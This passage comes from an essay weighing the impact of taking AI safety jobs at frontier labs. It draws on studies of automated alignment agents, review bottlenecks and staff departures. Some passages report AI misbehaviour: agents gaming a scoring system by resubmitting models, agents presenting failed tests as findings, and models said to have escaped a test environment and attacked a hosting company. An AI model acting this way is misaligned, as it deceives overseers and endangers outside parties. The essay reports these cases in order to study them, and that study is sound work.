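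The most direct evidence that they could comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, its fellows programme and UC Berkeley. Its automated alignment researchers, built from the model Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods and reading one another's results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on a single GPU, the type of chip labs use to train models. The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method closed on several benchmarks at once, and a method that significantly damaged the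 model's general abilities scored zero.

For all ten kinds of failure, the top method improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and tested. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of them, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's general abilities intact.

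The comparison is uneven because the researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing the results. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, compared with roughly four human ideas for each failure. As with the hundred applicants, if human and automated methods had been equally good on average and equally varied, the best of 150 would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four about 1.0. Chen and colleagues accept that the result favours the agents and do not treat it as a direct comparison. But the ability to make 150 attempts is a real advantage, and an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

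A second test is more relevant to whether a hire is worth having. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Human ideas still mattered, because all the runs drew on a human-written survey of research, but a starting idea from one more researcher brought no measurable improvement.

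In a test closer to a lab's real work, they also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and raised the early version's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures in the study, so these scores don't measure how much of the alignment team's whole job the agent did.

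These results are bad news for an applicant whose main skill is carrying out well-specified safety experiments. Anthropic says that Claude can already match or outperform skilled humans at this kind of work. If both the hire and the next candidate would hand it to agents, it no longer matters which of them would have done it faster or more neatly. This narrows the skill gap between them and also reduces the loss from leaving the post empty.

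Anthropic has also tried to measure how much AI contributes to its AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The second-highest level is work that AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous. Such ratings have no standard method, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The 26% also covers all research and development, so the share for safety research could be higher or lower.

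### What the agents could not do

The experiments by Chen and colleagues began with problems and benchmarks that people had already created. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left both tasks to the agents. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, they gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate computing budget, and open web access. The original papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

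The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who had answered the question beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents also started with hypotheses much like the human authors'. But they tested these on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them after disappointing first results, and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

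Other AI systems also reviewed the agents' drafts many times and identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again. Both spent less than half of their budget for using the model. Repeating one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures.

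Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them less open to other answers. Still, the scores were not borderline, and the failures occurred in the part of research that senior people do. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in its staff's work, where Claude still has large gaps in how well it chooses goals.

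Bad judgement in safety research can have worse consequences than a rejected paper. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that many alignment tasks have no clear test of success, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors which neither humans nor agents notice. A lab might then believe that its next model is safe when it isn't, even if no agent has tried to deceive anyone. If they are right, a researcher who can tell a convincing but wrong safety result from a sound one becomes more valuable as the number of results grows. In a mild example, Chen and colleagues found that 39 of 1,601 automated methods involved cheating, mostly resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Their monitor caught these, but they point out that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

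### Review as the bottleneck

When work becomes easier to produce, someone still has to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Halfway through, the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. These are proposed changes to the company's code, which a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The average per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and attributed a rise of about 46% to the tools themselves.

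The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

This supports the idea that human attention becomes scarce, but it doesn't establish that good reviewers become more valuable. The company coped largely by doing without human reviewers, and He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to reverse. That measure misses many defects, but if automated review is good enough for most software, a shortage of human reviewers may do a lab little harm. It would do more harm in safety research, where a hidden mistake may not show up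 as a crash or a customer complaint.

Human attention seems to be the limit inside Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint. Business Today reports that, by Anthropic's own account of its workforce, agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give them instructions, decisions or feedback. Setting up and supervising agents took up 22% of interactive AI sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. An extra employee would add something just by giving waiting agents competent answers.

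Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic told American regulators its headcount had grown more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, by which time Claude was writing over 90% of the contributions to its code. Revenue grew much faster than headcount, so the company may be hiring fewer people than it would have needed without AI. But such rapid hiring would be hard to explain if agents were simply replacing employees.

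An outside assessment supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements. Anthropic removed from the public version of the assessment most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers cannot check much of it.

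### Which skills gain and which lose

The same agents can make one hire matter less and another matter more. Suppose a safety project takes 100 hours, with 80 for writing code and running experiments and 20 for choosing what to test and judging the results. A researcher who is 10% quicker than the next candidate at the experimental work saves 8 hours, and one who is 10% quicker at choosing and judging saves 2.

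If agents make the experimental work ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, of which 20 are judgement. The quicker experimenter now saves 0.8 of an hour, or about 3% of the project, while the quicker judge still saves 2 hours, or about 7%. Speeding up one part of a process makes the remaining parts matter more, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. Time is also a poor measure of judgement, because a researcher who abandons a good idea after five hours, or pursues a bad one for a month, wastes everything the agents do in the meantime.

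Each researcher in the example can also complete about three and a half times as many projects as before. If the hire's work is 15% more valuable than the next candidate's would have been, that 15% now applies to a much larger total. So the skill gap grows in absolute terms even if AI helps everyone by the same proportion. It shrinks only when AI takes over the tasks at which the two candidates differ.

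This growth has a limit, because experiments need computing power. Mint reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. Business Today adds that the company considers the estimate conservative, and that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. If a safety team has a fixed allocation and its agents can already use all of it, a new researcher's projects replace somebody else's, and the gain is only the difference in quality between them. In that case a skilled experimenter would add very little, but someone who could pick the five experiments worth running out of a hundred proposals might add a great deal. So might a team leader who persuaded the company to raise the allocation.

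The problem gets worse as the failures become harder to study. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour on one chip. They expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only when agents work for days at a time, which would make every test slow and expensive. A team that can run ten such tests instead of a thousand has to rely much more on the person who chooses them.

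On this evidence, an applicant for a job that is mostly running other people's experiments should expect a small skill gap over the next candidate, probably well under a fifth of a standard deviation when many people have applied, and agents are likely to narrow it further. For someone who would set a team's direction or decide whether to trust its results, the gap could be several times larger because there are fewer strong candidates, but it could also be negative. Agents also increase the effect of both good and bad decisions in these roles, so a slightly worse judge of research problems who directs thousands of agents can waste far more than a slightly worse programmer.

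Neither estimate will necessarily stay accurate for as long as the hire is in the job. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research and development to leading a quarter of it. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the agents may do better. If someone is hired for their research judgement and stays for three years, agents could acquire much of that judgement in that time.

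## Which roles depend on who holds them

Even when the hire and the next candidate are almost equally skilled, they may do a job differently because they care about different things. An engineer who fears that AI could cause a catastrophe and one who thinks that fear is overblown will probably write much the same billing software, but they may write different reports on whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid.

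### The discretion test

A difference in values between the hire and the next candidate changes outcomes only where the role gives discretion over decisions that the employer can't fully specify beforehand or check afterwards. The two people must also be inclined to decide differently, and the results must be hard to reverse, because it hardly matters who made a choice that a colleague can undo the following week.

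One rough way to combine these conditions is to multiply them:

**values gap per year = n × d × s × w**

Here n is the number of decisions a year that the post leaves to its holder, and d is the share of them that the two candidates would make differently because of their values. Of those differences, s is the share that remain after managers overrule some and reviewers correct others. The last factor, w, is the average value of a remaining difference by the hire's own standards, and it is larger when decisions take longer to undo.

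Suppose that the person who leads tests for dangerous capabilities makes four decisions a year that could go either way. The next candidate would decide one of them differently, and there is an even chance that the difference would last. On average, hiring this person instead of the next candidate changes half a decision a year. A product engineer might make a thousand small choices a year, of which the next candidate would make ten differently, and code review or later rewriting might remove nine of those differences. That leaves one changed decision a year, twice the test lead's average. But the engineer's decision may concern a default setting, while the test lead's may affect whether the company releases a dangerous model.

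Few posts combine real power over safety with applicants who disagree about it. The posts with the most influence over safety attract people who already worry about it, so the next candidate would often make the same decisions. The next candidate for an ordinary engineering post may not worry about safety at all, but the post gives either person few chances to act on that concern. A hire's values should therefore make the most difference in posts with real power over safety that might otherwise go to somebody unconcerned.

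### Alignment and interpretability research

A lab can assign a researcher a topic and read the resulting paper, but it can't so easily see which experiments the researcher left out, or how hard they tried to disprove an encouraging result before reporting it. The researcher therefore has real discretion over both. But the next candidate for a junior post is probably another graduate of the same training programmes, with the same worries and similar habits, and would use that discretion in much the same way.

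The gap is larger for someone who sets a team's agenda, partly because people who are equally worried about AI disagree about what helps. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked the 22 people it thought best informed, whom it knew to hold a range of views, whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance AI capabilities. It received 11 replies and published them anonymously. Expert 2 thought some safety research closely tied to capabilities was worth pursuing, but wasn't highly confident. Expert 5 told readers not to publish capabilities advances at all, and to distrust "paper-thin excuses" about their relevance to alignment. Research leads with these two views would run very different teams, though both would call themselves safety-minded.

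The decision to publish is also the hardest one in this work to reverse. Expert 6 argued that the harm from capabilities research depends a good deal on how a lab uses and discloses it, and that careful handling can sometimes remove the harm entirely, though such precautions can easily fail. A researcher who persuades managers to hold back a technique that would speed up training could therefore make a lasting difference, because someone else hired for the role might prefer to publish it and take the credit.

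Researchers who can choose their own questions have little discretion in practice if they lack the resources to answer them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*, internal projects at OpenAI struggle to compete with ChatGPT for computing credits and approvals. A research lead who faces that competition has less discretion than the job title suggests.

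### Writing a model's specification

A model specification sets out how a model should behave. Anthropic calls Claude's a constitution. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explained why he had taken a job helping to design it. He thought that designing a character for increasingly superhuman models was an unprecedented technical and philosophical challenge, and that his background and skills suited it especially well. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team studying the effects of advanced AI and wrote about AI systems that seek power or scheme.

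Carlsmith also set out an argument against the work. Most of the existential risk from misalignment may come from models that disobey their specification, in which case the specification's wording hardly matters. In one version of this argument, anyone can write a rule against taking over the world, and the hard part is building a model that follows it. In the other, a robust rule is also hard to write, but developers are on course to fail first at getting models to obey. Carlsmith gave both versions some weight and had more sympathy for the first.

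He listed six reasons for trying anyway. A model that obeys its specification could still cause a catastrophe if the specification asks for the wrong thing. Ambiguous cases between plain obedience and flagrant disobedience might affect the risk of an AI takeover. A specification's contents may interact with developers' efforts to make models follow it. The contents also affect other risks, such as people misusing AI to gain power, and documents like this could matter in ways he didn't foresee. Finally, he thought he was especially well placed to contribute.

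Only the last reason is about Carlsmith. The other five would apply to anyone else in the post, so they support its importance but don't show that it matters who holds it. Better evidence of a values gap comes later in the essay, where he says he is substantially more worried about misalignment than the median person at Anthropic, among both leaders and staff. If someone with a more typical outlook would otherwise have had his influence on the document, he probably shifts its emphasis. He might, for example, want firmer instructions about accepting human correction.

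It is hard to say how much of that shift survives review and revision. Carlsmith joined to help with the design, so others share the decisions, and colleagues can read every line he drafts. Anthropic can also revise the document before it trains another model. But nobody can check in advance how each sentence will affect a model in situations the drafters didn't foresee. Reviewers can therefore approve wording without knowing its effects, which leaves the people who draft it with more influence than they would have over an ordinary company document.

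### Safeguards and dangerous-capability evaluation

People who test models for dangerous capabilities have to use judgment to interpret the results. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes that conclusion to test results and "expert assessments". In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the critical threshold. OpenAI says that a model at that level, given "the right tools and access", can discover new vulnerabilities in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

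Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many", how good the protection has to be, and which tools are the right ones. An evaluator also decides how hard to try to draw out the dangerous behaviour. After a half-hearted attempt, a dangerous model can score as well as a harmless one, and a manager who sees only the score can't tell the difference.

If a safety-minded candidate turned down an evaluation job, the lab would probably hire another evaluation specialist or a machine-learning engineer who isn't especially worried about catastrophe. Either would probably report a clear danger. They might act differently from the safety-minded candidate over a borderline result shortly before a launch, when another week of testing is expensive. The company's leaders make the final decision, and an evaluator influences it mostly through the evidence that reaches them. If they release a dangerous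 model because that evidence was too weak, withdrawing it later won't undo what people have already done with it.

Work on safeguards that run while people use a model, such as filters for dangerous requests, depends less on the values of the person doing it, because the lab can measure how often a filter fails and repair it the same day. Someone who writes the rules for when a model needs such safeguards has more influence, which may extend to other companies, since competitors can copy a rule's weaknesses along with its strengths. 80,000 Hours thinks the responsible scaling policy that Anthropic created in 2023, which ties safety measures to the dangers a model presents, influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies.

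### Information security

A theft of model weights is effectively irreversible, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. But a safety-minded security hire and the next candidate would disagree little about the need to prevent one. The next candidate is likely to be a security engineer from another technology company who may never have thought much about AI catastrophe but would still want to protect the weights. The lab would want the same for commercial reasons. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is, a claim it would not make about a job in communications.

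A security engineer from ordinary industry might concentrate on criminals outside the company, while a safety-minded hire might put more effort into stopping the lab's own models from escaping. They might also differ over how much inconvenience to impose on researchers. These differences have probably narrowed since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Escaping models are now a practical problem for any security engineer. For most of these posts, competence is likely to matter far more than motive.

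### Policy

The next candidate for a policy job may come from government or from another company's public-affairs department, and may be willing to argue against regulation. A safety-minded hire would often want the lab to take a different position. But the lab's leaders decide its position, and they would soon notice a lobbyist who argued for another one.

Who holds the role matters more before the leaders have made up their minds. Someone has to draft the options, define the terms and decide which risks to mention, and a definition that becomes law can last for years. Carlsmith, who works on something else and said he didn't know the details of Anthropic's advocacy, thought he might push harder for some kinds of regulation and be more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI. 80,000 Hours thinks governance staff at labs often do useful work, and credits them with contributing to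 the American executive order on safe AI. It also warns of a conflict of interest, since these employees help write the rules for their own company and its competitors.

A hire can sometimes negotiate extra discretion before starting. Carlsmith and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He could write freely on other subjects, including AI in general, as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. Another candidate might never have asked for these terms.

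### General engineering

The next candidate for an ordinary engineering job is more likely to be unconcerned about catastrophe than the next candidate for any safety role. But tests, reviewers and customers constrain most engineering work, so an engineer's values seldom affect the product. When they do, someone can usually change the code.

Expert 11 in the 80,000 Hours survey gave the exception of an employee who has an insight that would bring forward artificial general intelligence by six months and can choose whether to reveal it. An employer can't check for an idea that someone keeps to themselves, but very few engineers will ever have one that valuable. Expert 1 pointed to some jobs, usually senior ones, that greatly increase a lab's capabilities without teaching skills useful for safety. Examples include raising money and promoting the lab's results. A worried employee could tone down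 the promotion, but the lab would notice because it hired them to promote its work.

Who holds a role matters more when the role is senior. Expert 4 would favour taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety from within if the post was very senior, but would advise against it if it was junior. A manager who decides what to train next, or when to stop a training run, makes decisions that nobody else at the lab can easily check. The runner-up for that post may well be an ambitious colleague with no particular worry about catastrophe. This combination should produce the largest values gap, but such posts are rare, and an outside applicant will seldom get one without years of work that advances capabilities.

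### What happened when the holders left

If a role depends on who holds it, the work should change when that person leaves. OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Several senior members resigned in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. 80,000 Hours writes that the team reportedly never got the promised computing power. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, complained publicly that safety had come second to products, and soon joined Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the alignment work almost immediately, but he too left for Anthropic that August.

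OpenAI filled the leading role within days and lost the replacement within about three months. It continued to publish alignment research, though much of what appeared that summer had begun under the old team. But it no longer had a separate team with a claim to a fixed share of computing power. Leaders who cared a great deal about safety had evidently been unable to enforce that claim, so it's doubtful that equally concerned successors would have done better. Leike's public resignation, however, did depend on him, since someone less worried might have accepted the shortage and stayed.

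OpenAI's Head of Preparedness post is a second, better documented case. The company announced its Preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry of MIT. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reports that OpenAI later moved him to work on AI reasoning and that other researchers left soon afterwards. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head, and *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had warned that the job would be "stressful". About five weeks later, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reported that Altman had given the post to Dylan Scandinaro, who came from an AI safety team at Anthropic.

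Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role". Employers are hardly neutral when they announce a hire, but if he meant it, the next candidate would have been clearly weaker. His praise is weaker evidence that the two would have differed in values. Scandinaro wrote of a risk of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", and other serious candidates for a job preparing for catastrophes would probably have agreed with him.

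He held the post in its original form for about six months. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both accounts put specialists in charge of separate risks, but they differ on whether the team still exists. The Italian news agency Adnkronos reported in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

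Both of OpenAI's announcements about Astra came after this change, which is some evidence that cautious decisions didn't depend on one person running a central team. But they also came within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, when caution was easy to justify. They don't show how OpenAI would handle an ambiguous result under the new arrangement if there had been no recent incident. The episode does show that an employer can take discretion back, so an applicant who expects to use a post's authority for three years may have it for six months.

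The effects of other departures are harder to trace. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026, and there seems to be no public account of who succeeded him, how soon, or whether the research changed. Anthropic later transferred engineers into safeguards work, which probably gave the area more staff, but it isn't clear from the transfers who now chooses the research questions. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved that team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Achiam and the safety leader Johannes Heidecke had both left by August. OpenAI was by then calling Jain its head of safety, so it had apparently covered Heidecke's responsibilities within weeks. David Robinson,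 who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit more recently. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote in The Atlantic that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants.

Outsiders can learn from these cases whether a lab filled the position, but almost nothing about whether the new person makes different decisions from their predecessor. Public cases also probably exaggerate how often a departure disrupts the work, because a safety lead who leaves after a quarrel makes news, while one who hands over to a like-minded deputy usually doesn't.

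### Whether concern is enough

Some people who worry about AI think a concerned employee is better than an unconcerned one in almost any post. Expert 8 argued that much of the benefit of safety researchers comes from their influence on norms and organisations, and that other fields will eventually have to adopt their findings, so it helps to have people in those fields who understand the risks. Expert 8 thought their contribution to capabilities would be slight. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021, so one more adds about a six-thousandth to the field's work. That figure understates one person's contribution at a frontier lab, where far fewer people work much closer to the most powerful models. Expert 9 thought individual top researchers and engineers accounted for large amounts of progress.

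Expert 10 also thought one engineer has little effect on capabilities, and suggested spending at least 95% of working time doing the job well and the rest understanding the company's decisions and speaking up about the troubling ones, because criticism is more powerful coming from a high performer. Such an employee might also cooperate more readily with the safety team than the next candidate would.

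Others doubt that concern about safety is enough, even in a safety role. In online arguments over whether 80,000 Hours should advertise safety jobs at OpenAI, critics said a hire also needs political skill, resistance to social pressure and a detailed view of which research helps, and that the lab doesn't select for these. They argued that a typical hire who lacks these qualities will do work that achieves nothing or mainly improves the lab's products, while making the company look more respectable. The lab can steer a junior employee toward capabilities work without a transfer to another team, by repeatedly proposing projects near the blurry line between safety and capabilities until the employee can no longer refuse. Defenders replied that people who took jobs in alignment research had generally kept doing it, and that published results could help others even if OpenAI ignored them.

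80,000 Hours accepts part of the criticism. It has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to apply for other roles instead. It thinks these companies suit people who understand the risks well, are less sensitive than average to social pressure, and could afford to leave. It thinks they also need social skills if the job depends on persuading others. Someone who argues badly for caution may convince colleagues that the case for it is weak. In the survey, Expert 11 advised people to stay out of capabilities research altogether if they can't judge whether they are improving relations between the major labs and the public. Expert 3 thought the harm of hastening dangerous AI completely outweighed any cultural influence a worried employee might have.

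The survey's count of opinions can't settle the matter because half the people approached didn't reply, the answers date from before June 2023, and the question was about jobs that advance capabilities, while the later argument was about jobs meant to reduce risk.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the hire with different alternatives. The critics claim that a typical hire's work is harmful, so that v(h, L) is below zero. The other side claims that it is less harmful than the next candidate's would be, so that v(h, L) is greater than v(r, L). Both can be true. Suppose a concerned but politically inept hire would have an effect of −2 in the post, and an unconcerned next candidate −3. Leaving aside where either would otherwise work, and effects on anyone else, the hire's impact is:

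−2 − q·(−3) = 3q − 2

The hire improves matters by 1 if the lab would otherwise fill the post with someone else, and makes them worse by 2 if the post would stay empty. The hire breaks even when the chance of the post being filled anyway is two thirds. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for specialist posts that the lab struggles to fill, including some of the safety posts with the most discretion.

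An ordinary engineering post is easier to fill, but the two candidates' effects can also differ less. If the safety-minded hire's effect were −2.9 and the other candidate's were −3, the hire would do some good only if the fill probability was above about 97%, and the gain could be no more than 0.1. A concerned engineer who is slightly better at the job than the next candidate, and who never has occasion to act on that concern, could do more harm than the next candidate would.

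## Where the displaced candidate and the hire would otherwise work

The hire's counterfactual impact depends on what the hire and the next candidate would each do elsewhere, as well as on how they compare inside the lab. If the hire accepts, the next candidate takes some other job, and the hire gives one up. The terms for these jobs in the formula are q·v(r, E) and v(h, O), and either can be larger than the difference between two good candidates for the same post.

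### The displacement chain

A displaced candidate who takes a job that somebody else would have had causes what 80,000 Hours called "complicated ripple effects".

Suppose there are three safety posts, one each at a lab, an independent evaluator and a university. A person's work is worth their skill multiplied by 3 at the lab, by 2 at the evaluator and by 1 at the university. The hire has a skill of 10, and three other candidates, Ben, Carla and Dan, have 9, 8 and 7. Better candidates get better posts, and anyone without a post leaves the field. The hire's only alternative to the lab is a job of no value to safety.

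| Post | If the hire accepts | If the hire declines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Hire, 30 | Ben, 27 | 3 |
| Evaluator | Ben, 18 | Carla, 16 | 2 |
| University | Carla, 8 | Dan, 7 | 1 |

The hire improves the lab's work by 3, but the field gains 6. Without Dan, the university post would have stayed empty if the lab had not made the hire. All of Carla's 8 would then count as a gain, and the field's total gain would be 13.

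The comparison that gives 3 is the Simple Analysis, which Todd criticised in his thesis. His own "Sophisticated Analysis" accounts for the Iteration Effect by counting every step in the chain, which here gives 6. He argued that consequences calculated this way usually determine which career is ethically preferable.

An applicant can also make the opposite mistake and claim too much credit. The formula counts Ben's work at the evaluator, v(r, E), as 18. But Carla would have done work worth 16 there, so S, the term for everyone else's changes, offsets most of that value. In the example S is −15, and the total is 30 − 27 + 18 − 15 = 6. Someone who frees a colleague to join an evaluator should claim full credit for that colleague's work there only if the evaluator had nobody else to hire.

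If everyone did each job equally well, the only difference along the chain would come from filling a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. The hire's impact, before subtracting the outside option, would then be the value of filling that last post, however important the first one was.

### When the chain is too long to follow

Real chains of displacement can't be traced far. One early discussion among effective altruists dealt with this through a series of less and less naive answers, starting with someone who considers only a job's direct consequences. They then notice that a substitute would do the same work, and decide that only the salary matters, because the substitute would spend it differently. Next they account for anything else they would do differently from the substitute. Then they add the headcount effect, but this is small if people move easily between industries, so the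 money again seems to matter most.

But the people who move also displace others, who displace others in turn, and nobody can add up so many small effects one by one. The simplifying assumption in the discussion was that the market uses workers roughly efficiently both before and after the newcomer arrives. On that assumption, jobs reshuffle until one more person is doing the most productive work that was not yet getting done, so it makes no difference which job the newcomer picks.

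The discussion then qualified this. Governments and philanthropists pay for some work that the market would not, so the extra work is whatever somebody rewards most at the margin. Workers also differ in skill, so a researcher adds roughly one researcher's worth of the most valuable research still undone, whichever employer they join. Someone with two skills can affect the outcome by choosing which to use, unless other people with the same two skills are undecided and would switch to compensate.

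The last step of the argument is that workers care about more than money. If some people accept lower pay for work they believe in, their preferences help determine which jobs get filled. Someone who chooses a job for altruistic reasons therefore slightly changes what the workforce as a whole is willing to do, and so the mix of jobs that get done, just as a donor slightly changes what people are willing to pay for. The later steps were tentative, and the argument had an exception for people whose values are so unusual that they take jobs nobody else would consider.

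This reasoning applies fairly well to ordinary engineering posts, because many software engineers could work either at a frontier lab or at another technology company, and a small change in pay may be enough to move some of them. It applies much less well to specialised safety work. There are about 600 technical safety staff in the world, and perhaps half a dozen plausible candidates for a given leadership post, so there may be nobody who is nearly undecided between two jobs. Pay doesn't seem to balance supply and demand either. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said METR had been struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. Training new specialists would also take time, and AI may change which skills are scarce before they are ready.

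### One replacement or the whole field

If nobody can trace the chain, an applicant needs a shortcut. A simulation by a writer in the effective altruism movement tested three. It had two fields, each with its own people and jobs. People varied in talent and jobs varied in how much they let people achieve, with a few very high values in both cases. A person's output was their talent multiplied by the job's value. The most talented person in each field got the best job, the second most talented got the second best, and so on. Anyone left without a job produced nothing. The program then picked a jobholder at random from each field, treated the two as one person who could work in either, and calculated which field that person should choose. It did this 10,000 times for each of four scenarios.

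The naive method, the single comparison and the full comparison correspond to the three ways of counting the surgeon's impact. The full comparison served as the correct answer. The replacement method, borrowed from baseball statistics, subtracts the output of the weakest person who could still get a job in the field. The table shows how often each method chose field A.

| Scenario | Naive | Single comparison | Replacement | Full comparison |
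|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical fields, each with 1,000 people and 100 jobs | 49.9% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| Same sizes, but people in A are more talented | 69.6% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| A has 1,000 people and 100 jobs; B has 100 people and 10 jobs | 50.7% | 26.0% | 53.4% | 49.4% |
| A has 1,000 people for 100 jobs; B has 200 people for 100 jobs | 67.9% | 55.8% | 56.2% | 56.5% |

The single comparison goes wrong in the third scenario, where it favored the larger field only 26% of the time, against 49% for the full comparison. It considers only the next most talented person, who is usually closer behind in a large field than in a small one, so anyone in a large field looks dispensable. It leaves out the many more people further down the large field who each move one place.

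Suppose that jobholders' talent runs evenly from 20 down to 10 and that all the jobs are equally important. In a field of 100 jobs, someone with a talent of 15 is about 0.1 better than the next person and has about 50 people below them in the chain of displacement. In a field of ten jobs, they are about 1 better than the next person and have about five people below them. The gains along the chain add up to roughly 5 in either field, so the person would have about the same impact in both.

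The percentages show how often each method chose field A, not how often it chose correctly. In the third scenario, a coin toss would have chosen A almost exactly as often as the full comparison did. Still, if one method chose A in 26% of runs and another in 49%, they must have disagreed in at least 23% of runs. The writer preferred the replacement method but saw only a 15% chance that adopting it would noticeably increase people's impact.

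This matters for senior safety posts, which have few suitable candidates. A large gap between the hire and the next candidate benefits the lab, but is a poor reason to prefer a small specialism to a large one, because a longer chain of smaller gaps can be worth just as much. The simulation also assumed that people who leave the field produce nothing, but someone who misses out on a job at a frontier lab may do harm elsewhere.

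### Where the next candidate goes

Many people who come close to getting a job at one lab could get one at another. In March 2026, Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reported that Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, was leaving for Anthropic. Scandinaro had left Anthropic that winter to become OpenAI's Head of Preparedness. If the next candidate for a safety post joins a rival's safety team instead, the hire has helped that lab too, and may have helped it a lot if it has few such people.

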